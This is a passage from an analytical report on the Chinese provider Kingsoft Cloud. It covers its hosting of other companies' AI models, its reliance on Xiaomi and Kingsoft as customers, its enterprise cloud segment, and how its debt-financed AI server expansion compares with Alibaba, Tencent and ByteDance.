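### Hosting other companies' models

Kingsoft Cloud has no large language model of its own to sell through StarFlow, so it depends on agreements with model developers and on open models, whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to download and run.

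DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, greatly improved Kingsoft Cloud's position by releasing R1 in January 2025. R1 is a model that works through problems in steps before answering, and DeepSeek allowed anyone to use it commercially. Cloud providers across China added it within weeks, and Kingsoft Cloud began hosting DeepSeek's models that year. Kingsoft Cloud needed enough accelerators to hold the models and engineers who could run them efficiently, but it did not have to pay for years of research first.

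By mid-2026, more than 230 enterprise customers were using StarFlow's 120 models. Liu said Chinese users had preferred foreign models for writing software but were increasingly choosing Chinese ones such as GLM and K3. GLM comes from the Beijing company Zhipu, and K3 is evidently Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Liu also said customers often chose Chinese models for routine work because they were good value. In November, Zou described office tools and personal assistants as the next applications to move from trials to wide use, according to ITBear's transcript.

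Kingsoft Cloud's managers presented its lack of an in-house model as an advantage. Alibaba has reason to promote its own Qwen models, while Kingsoft Cloud's sales staff can recommend whichever model a customer likes best. Managers also said that model developers work with the company to make their models run faster, in some cases sharing unpublished parameters. The managers claimed that Kingsoft Cloud sometimes matched the developers' own efficiency.

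Any competitor with enough accelerators can offer the same open models as Kingsoft Cloud. Alibaba can sell DeepSeek's models as well as its own Qwen, and developers such as Moonshot sell direct access to their models. Being neutral may help Kingsoft Cloud win a customer, but it gives the customer little reason to stay if another provider is cheaper or faster. Whether MaaS becomes a lasting business for the company probably depends more on efficiency and access to accelerators than on how many models it offers.

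### Xiaomi and Kingsoft as customers

Kingsoft Cloud calls its sales to the Xiaomi and Kingsoft groups ecosystem revenue. They more than doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026:

| Quarter | Ecosystem revenue (million yuan) | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | about 375 | about 20% |
| Q2 2025 | about 630 | about 27% |
| Q3 2025 | 691 | 28% |
| Q2 2026 | 810 | 26% |

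The figures in the first two rows are calculated from the growth rates that management gave a year later. Ecosystem revenue was 1.82 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2025. Most of the increase in the two groups' share had happened by mid-2025, and since then the rest of the business has grown about as fast as revenue from the two groups.

It is less clear what Xiaomi runs on this computing. In August 2026, Zou spoke of Xiaomi expanding AI across its "human car home ecosystem", the company's term for its phones, cars and household devices. Xiaomi also develops a family of AI models called MiMo, which Zou did not mention. It would be natural for Xiaomi to train or run MiMo on Kingsoft Cloud's accelerators, particularly since the head of Xiaomi's AI platform department sits on Kingsoft Cloud's board, but this is an inference. So is any claim that a particular feature in Xiaomi's cars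 depends on Kingsoft Cloud.

The connection with Kingsoft's office software is better documented. Kingsoft Corporation says it relies on Kingsoft Cloud's computing to bring AI to its office and games businesses. The main AI product for the office business is WPS AI, the assistant built into WPS Office. The whole suite runs on 678 million devices a month, so even light use of AI could require a lot of inference. Kingsoft Corporation does not say how many WPS Office users use the AI features, or how much of that inference Kingsoft Cloud handles.

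Zou also called Kingsoft Cloud the "only strategic cloud platform" for the two groups. He did not define "strategic", and the phrase does not rule out Xiaomi buying computing from other providers.

In June 2026 Kingsoft Cloud's shareholders raised the limit on its transactions with Xiaomi to a combined 10 billion yuan for 2026 and 2027, 39% more than before. Hong Kong's listing rules require such limits for regular dealings with a major shareholder such as Xiaomi, and the other shareholders must approve large ones. This protects them from deals on poor terms for the company, which a major shareholder could use its influence to get. The limit does not oblige Xiaomi to buy anything.

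At the second quarter's pace, Xiaomi and Kingsoft together would spend about 3.2 billion yuan a year. The new limit for Xiaomi alone averages 5 billion yuan a year. If it covers only cloud services sold to Xiaomi, spending would have to rise by more than half to reach it. The higher limit still suggests that management expects demand to grow, since it probably wouldn't have asked shareholders for so much extra room otherwise. In November 2025, Zou said the company expected to make fairly full use of that year's limit.

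### Customers outside the two groups

Revenue from Kingsoft Cloud's five largest customers outside the ecosystem grew by 51% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Judging from the totals, all outside revenue grew by about 32%, so revenue from the largest customers grew faster than revenue from the rest. Management did not say whether it compared the same five customers in both years. If it took the five largest in each year, some of the growth could reflect a change in which customers were included.

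The figure suggests that growth depends on Xiaomi and also on a few large outside buyers, whose orders might be just as hard to replace.

The pattern was similar in 2025. In its annual report, Kingsoft Cloud counts 216 public cloud customers that each spent more than 700,000 yuan, three fewer than in 2024. Their average spending rose from 19.7 to 30.3 million yuan, and they accounted for nearly all public cloud revenue. The company grew because large customers, the kind it already had, spent more. StarFlow's 230 enterprise customers could widen this base, but some may already be large cloud customers and others may spend very little.

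Managers say the AI business serves internet companies, frontier AI laboratories, makers of robots and self-driving vehicles, scientific AI companies, financial technology firms, games studios and video services. In the second quarter of 2026 it delivered large clusters to "leading" robotics and autonomous driving companies, which it did not name. These customers may want secrecy because competitors could infer something about their plans from the size of a cluster. Without names, outsiders cannot check the customers' finances or whether several of them have the same backers.

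The customers Kingsoft Cloud names are mostly public bodies and hospitals, including Wuhan's data bureau, Yichang Central People's Hospital and Zhujiang Hospital of Southern Medical University. They are generally customers of its enterprise cloud business.

### Enterprise cloud and Camelot

Enterprise cloud brought in 2.93 billion yuan in 2025, 5.3% more than in 2024. Much of the work is connecting an organisation's old systems and then adding new services. At the hospital in Yichang, Kingsoft Cloud helped build a data platform and an electronic record system that serves more than 8,000 patients a day. It also leads a government research project on virtual surgery, and more than 30 hospitals have installed the project's platform.

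Kingsoft's office software helps sell some of these systems. Kingsoft Cloud and Kingsoft Office, the maker of WPS, offer government departments an on-premises machine that combines AI computing with office tools. Hospitals can use WPS AI to summarise records and draft documents. These customers buy AI but may not use any of the accelerators in Kingsoft Cloud's own data centres.

Camelot, the IT contractor that Kingsoft Cloud took over in 2021, sells teller and branch systems to banks, along with software to detect money laundering and fraud. Banks usually need many people to adapt these systems, connect them to their other software and maintain them. This is the main reason most of the group's employees work in solution development and services, which cost the group 2.31 billion yuan in 2025, or 79% of enterprise cloud revenue.

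Managers hope that AI will give these employees more valuable work. They have begun to promote forward-deployed engineering ("FDE"), in which engineers work closely with a customer to fit AI into its business. Zou said in November 2026 that enterprise customers were showing broad interest, but FDE has not yet visibly increased enterprise cloud revenue. That revenue fell by about 1% in the second quarter of 2026, and 凤凰网财经 reports that it fell by a further 0.6% in the third, to 721 million yuan.

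When an analyst asked about the slowdown in August, vice president Yu Jun gave three reasons. Rising hardware prices had forced government agencies and state-owned companies to revise their budgets, which delayed orders. Enterprise projects also tend to finish in the second half of the year. Finally, the company was moving from one-off projects to running systems for customers over time, and it reports revenue from running those systems as public cloud.

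The third-quarter figure gives little support to the seasonal explanation so far, although many projects could still finish in the fourth quarter. The change in business model is harder to assess because Yu did not say how much revenue had moved from enterprise cloud to public cloud. If the amount is large, enterprise cloud is healthier than its revenue suggests, and some of public cloud's growth comes from work that the company would once have counted as enterprise cloud.

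## How is the expansion paid for, and how large is it by Chinese standards?

Kingsoft Cloud pays for its AI servers with loans, leases, share sales and cash from its operations. It has never made an annual profit, and in the first nine months of 2026 its liabilities grew by 82%. Its spending is very large for a company of its size but small compared with Alibaba's or Tencent's.

### Losses and adjusted profits

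The net loss fell from 1.98 billion yuan in 2024 to 944 million in 2025, mostly because the 2024 figure included a 920 million yuan write-down of public cloud equipment that the company concluded would not earn back its book value. Without the write-down, the 2024 loss would have been about 1.06 billion, and the improvement in 2025 only about 115 million. The write-down probably also reduced the 2025 loss a little, because it left less equipment value to depreciate.

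Managers usually emphasise adjusted figures. Adjusted operating profit and adjusted net profit both leave out impairments and the shares and options given to employees. Adjusted operating profit also leaves out the amortisation of intangible assets. Adjusted net profit also leaves out currency gains and losses, but it includes interest.

Kingsoft Cloud's adjusted operating loss, which excludes share-based pay, shrank from 431 million yuan in 2024 to 152 million in 2025. Share-based pay more than doubled over the same period, to 447 million. When it is counted as a cost, the operating loss before the impairment fell only from 819 million to 773 million.

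Adjusted EBITDA makes Kingsoft Cloud look even more profitable, because it also excludes interest, tax and all depreciation. It reached 1.85 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 32% of revenue, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Depreciation and amortisation came to slightly more than that, at 1.86 billion yuan. EBITDA is a poor measure of profit for a company whose fastest-growing cost is servers, though it can help lenders judge how much cash is available for interest.

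Kingsoft Cloud made a small adjusted operating profit in the fourth quarter of 2024, slipped back into loss, and returned to profit on that measure in the third quarter of 2025. Kingsoft Cloud (2025) also announced an adjusted net profit of 28.7 million yuan for that quarter. A one-off subsidy contributed to that net profit. Other income, where companies generally record such grants, rose from 17 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to about 175 million in the second, so the adjusted net profit may have depended on the subsidy.

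Kingsoft Cloud made its first operating profit without adjustments in the second quarter of 2026. Pulse 2.0's *Kingsoft Cloud* gives the margin as 0.7%, which works out at a little over 20 million yuan. The company also made 35 million yuan from selling equipment in the first half, which counts towards operating profit. If most of those sales fell in the second quarter, they could account for the whole profit.

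### The third quarter of 2026

The third quarter was stronger. The operating profit more than doubled from the previous quarter, but the net loss was still larger than a year earlier:

| Million yuan | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,478 | 3,478 |
| Depreciation and amortisation in the cost of revenue | 650 | 1,230 |
| Operating profit or loss | −145 | 48 |
| Interest expense | 137 | 205 |
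| Net loss | 8 | 118 |

AI cloud gross billings rose by 115% to 1.68 billion yuan, but the gross margin only rose from 15.4% to 15.5%. Direct costs other than depreciation, such as bandwidth, rack space and staff, fell from about 58% of revenue to 49%. Higher spending on equipment offset this saving, as depreciation and amortisation rose from 26% of revenue to 35%. Operating profit improved because revenue grew while the gross margin held steady, and because operating expenses fell by 6.4%.

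Growth can raise operating profit and still widen the net loss, because operating profit is calculated before interest. Suppose a company borrows 100 million yuan at 5% to buy a cluster that will last five years. Each year, customers pay 40 million for it, running costs are 18 million, and depreciation is 20 million. The cluster adds 2 million a year to operating profit, but interest in the first year is 5 million, so the net loss grows by 3 million that year.

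凤凰网财经 reports that Kingsoft Cloud's interest was more than four times its operating profit. That explains why the company was still losing money, but interest alone cannot explain why the loss grew, because the operating result improved by 193 million yuan while interest rose by only 68 million. The result after interest was therefore about 125 million yuan better than a year earlier.

The rest of the change came from items outside the main business, which added about 274 million yuan net in the third quarter of 2025 but only about 39 million a year later. These items included the one-off subsidy and probably currency gains, since a currency loss in the first half of 2025 had become a gain by the end of the year. The underlying business therefore improved more than the two net losses suggest, but it still did not earn enough to pay its interest.

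### Shares, loans and leases

Kingsoft Cloud raised more than 4 billion yuan before costs by selling shares in 2025, which helps explain why it ended the year with 6.02 billion yuan in cash despite its losses. In April it raised about $208 million by selling American depositary shares and ordinary shares. Kingsoft Corporation agreed to buy about 69 million more ordinary shares at the same price, for roughly HK$400 million, and completed the purchase in June. A Hong Kong placing that closed in October raised about HK$2.8 billion.

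Selling shares would be more expensive now. The Hong Kong share price fell by about 43% between the end of 2025 and 24 November 2026, so raising the same amount would take about three-quarters more shares. In 2026 the company has relied on other sources, and its liabilities have grown quickly:

| Billion yuan | End of 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 10.09 | 13.73 | 20.70 |
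| Short- and long-term borrowings | 6.37 | 6.68 | 8.79 |
| Owed to related parties | 2.93 | 4.44 | 5.41 |
| Other non-current liabilities | 2.65 | 4.16 | 7.44 |
| Remaining liabilities | 5.46 | 6.53 | 10.02 |
| Total liabilities | 17.42 | 21.81 | 31.66 |

Nearly 70% of the nine-month increase came in the third quarter. Borrowings accounted for only 2.1 billion of the 9.9 billion yuan added in those three months.

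At the end of 2025, Kingsoft Cloud had secured 2.84 billion yuan of its borrowings with equipment and receivables that had a book value of 2.77 billion yuan. Lenders that accept servers as security risk the hardware losing value faster than the borrower repays the loan.

Xiaomi and Kingsoft Corporation both lend to Kingsoft Cloud and buy from it. The amount Kingsoft Cloud owes to related parties rose by about 2.5 billion yuan in nine months, but the third-quarter announcement does not identify those parties or divide the total into loans, leases and ordinary bills, so Xiaomi's share of the financing is unclear. Kingsoft Corporation has the means to lend more. 第一财经 reported that it held about 27.5 billion yuan in cash resources at the end of September, but this does not mean it guarantees Kingsoft Cloud's debts.

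With a finance lease, Kingsoft Cloud pays no purchase price upfront. It records the server as an asset and the future payments as a debt, much as if it had borrowed to buy the server. EBITDA looks better because the cost is recorded as depreciation and interest instead of rent. Operating cash flow also looks better, because US accounting rules treat repayment of the lease debt as a financing payment.

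This would help to explain why liabilities rose by 4.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 even though the company paid out 102 million yuan more in financing activities than it received.

Kingsoft Cloud has a thin financial cushion. In June, its assets due to turn into cash within a year exceeded its debts due within a year by only 121 million yuan. Shareholders' equity was 8.79 billion yuan at the end of September, but more than half of that corresponds to goodwill, the premium the company paid for businesses it acquired. Goodwill cannot be sold to repay a loan. In the interim accounts, management concluded that the company could continue as a going concern, citing its cash and credit facilities with banks and other institutions.

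### Did operating cash flow cover the spending?

Li Yi, the chief financial officer, said that operating cash flow covered almost 100% of the third quarter's cash capital expenditure of 6.2 billion yuan. The arithmetic is correct, since operating cash flow was 6.195 billion yuan. But that cash flow was 1.8 times the quarter's revenue, so most of it cannot have been ordinary earnings from the quarter's sales.

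Adding depreciation and other non-cash costs back to the net loss gives roughly 1.2 billion yuan. Receivables fell by about 0.2 billion yuan between June and September as customers paid old bills. That leaves about 4.8 billion yuan to explain.

Delaying payments to suppliers could account for only part of the 4.8 billion yuan. Running costs and operating expenses, excluding depreciation, were around 2.2 billion yuan for the quarter, so even paying none of them would not have saved that much. The most likely explanation is that customers paid in advance for computing. This would also fit the 6.8 billion yuan increase in other non-current liabilities and the remaining liabilities, though some of that increase probably comes from leases and unpaid equipment bills. The company has not explained what the other non-current liabilities are.

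Advance payments would be a sensible way to finance a cluster, because the customer who wants it takes on part of the risk. They would also make the third quarter's operating cash flow hard to repeat, because Kingsoft Cloud would have to supply the computing in later quarters, when it would record revenue but receive little new cash. Operating cash flow has already varied, from about 0.5 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.85 billion in the second and 6.2 billion in the third.

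The comparison also leaves out equipment the company obtained without paying cash upfront. Property and equipment rose 7.0 billion yuan during the quarter even after about 1.2 billion of depreciation, so the company must have added at least 8 billion. Around 2 billion of this probably came through leases, other financing or bills it had not yet paid.

### Measuring capital expenditure

Kingsoft Cloud's annual report gives capital expenditure of 4.99 billion yuan for 2025, including spending financed by third parties. Its interim report gives 4.95 billion yuan for the first half of 2025 alone. The interim figure includes leased assets, most of which the annual figure evidently leaves out.

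Li used the broader measure in August 2026. According to Benzinga, she said the 6.2 billion yuan invested in the first half was more than 75% of the previous year's total, which puts 2025 at no more than about 8.3 billion. She kept the plan for 2026 at 15 billion, an increase of about 80% on the same measure. The plan is three times the 5 billion in the annual report, but that figure uses the narrower measure. First-half investment had risen by only 26%, so most of the planned increase was still to come.

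Much of the spending came in the third quarter. Adding that quarter's 6.2 billion yuan in cash spending to the first-half figure gives a nine-month total of 12.4 billion, although some of the cash may have paid for equipment already counted. Replacing the cash figure with the 8 billion estimated from the balance sheet raises the total to more than 14 billion. Unless purchases dropped sharply after September, the company is likely to exceed its August plan.

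### Price rises and server lifetimes

In June 2026, Kingsoft Cloud announced price rises of 15% to 50%. The cost of hardware was rising, and chips were scarce enough that customers had few cheaper alternatives. Managers said in August that the company had passed its higher costs on to both storage and computing customers, and had sometimes increased its profit as well. Most storage customers accepted the rises fairly easily.

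Many customers have long contracts, so a price rise does not reach them all at once. But the company did reprice some existing AI contracts, and gave this as the main reason for its higher gross margin in the third quarter. If all AI customers had been paying just 15% more, the increase would have accounted for about 220 million yuan of that quarter's billings, or about 40% of gross profit. The margin improved only slightly from the second quarter, so either the rises reached few contracts or higher costs offset most of the benefit.

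Profit also depends on how long the company expects its servers to last. A server that costs 1 million yuan and has no resale value adds 250,000 yuan a year to costs if the company depreciates it over four years, or 200,000 over five. The longer estimate raises reported profit in the early years without bringing in any cash. That estimate is reasonable if customers will still rent a five-year-old accelerator at a good price. If they won't, the company will have to write the server down, as it did with older equipment in 2024.

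Depreciation will probably keep rising even if Kingsoft Cloud stops buying equipment. In the third quarter, it was about 7% of the average book value of property and equipment. At the same rate, depreciation on the equipment held at the end of September would be about 1.45 billion yuan a quarter. The increase of about 240 million yuan from the third quarter is five times that quarter's operating profit. New servers should also bring in revenue, but a cluster waiting for network equipment or a customer may incur interest costs before it earns anything.

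### Beside China's larger clouds

The research firm Omdia estimated that companies in mainland China spent $12.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. It put Alibaba's share at about 34%, Huawei's at 17% and Tencent's at 10%. Kingsoft Cloud's public cloud revenue that quarter was 1.63 billion yuan, equal to a little under 2% of the total.

The company is more important in AI computing. Omdia put China's AI cloud market at 22.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. Kingsoft Cloud billed about 730 million yuan for AI in the second quarter and less in the first, so its share may have been 5% or 6%. The comparison is rough because Omdia may have counted different services, and the market has changed a good deal since then.

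| Company | Share of AI cloud, first half of 2025 | In-house AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 35.8% | Yes, from its T-Head unit |
| ByteDance | 14.8% | In development in early 2026, according to press reports |
| Huawei | 13.1% | Yes, Ascend |
| Tencent | 7.0% | Yes, Zixiao; also invests in the chipmaker Enflame |
| Baidu | 6.1% | Yes, Kunlun |
| Kingsoft Cloud | perhaps 5–6% | None disclosed |

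A cloud company that designs its own chips can avoid paying another designer's profit margin and can adapt the chips to its own models. But it needs a factory to make them, so the shortage still affects it.

Kingsoft Cloud's budget of 15 billion yuan for the year is small compared with spending by Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Tencent's reported capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, it would spend Kingsoft Cloud's annual budget in about 17 days. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about 127 billion yuan a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026.

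These groups also have profitable businesses in advertising, games or shopping to help pay for their data centres. Kingsoft Cloud's cash capital expenditure in the third quarter was about 1.8 times its revenue, a level of spending it could not keep up for long without outside money or advance payments.

But the gap in spending differs from the gap in computing available to customers. Tencent and ByteDance use much of their equipment for their own apps and models, while Kingsoft Cloud buys servers mainly to rent them out. Capital expenditure can also include buildings, networks and equipment not yet installed. When hardware prices rise, a company can spend more without getting more computing. Computing that it rents for short periods may not count as capital expenditure.

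Server counts are even less informative. Kingsoft Cloud had about 102,900 servers in June 2026, 1.4% more than six months earlier, while the book value of its property and equipment rose 36%. An ordinary server with two processors and a server with eight advanced accelerators each count as one, although the second can cost many times as much. To estimate usable AI capacity, an outsider would need to know how many accelerators of each type are running, how much memory they have, how fast the links between them are, and how many the company has promised to customers.
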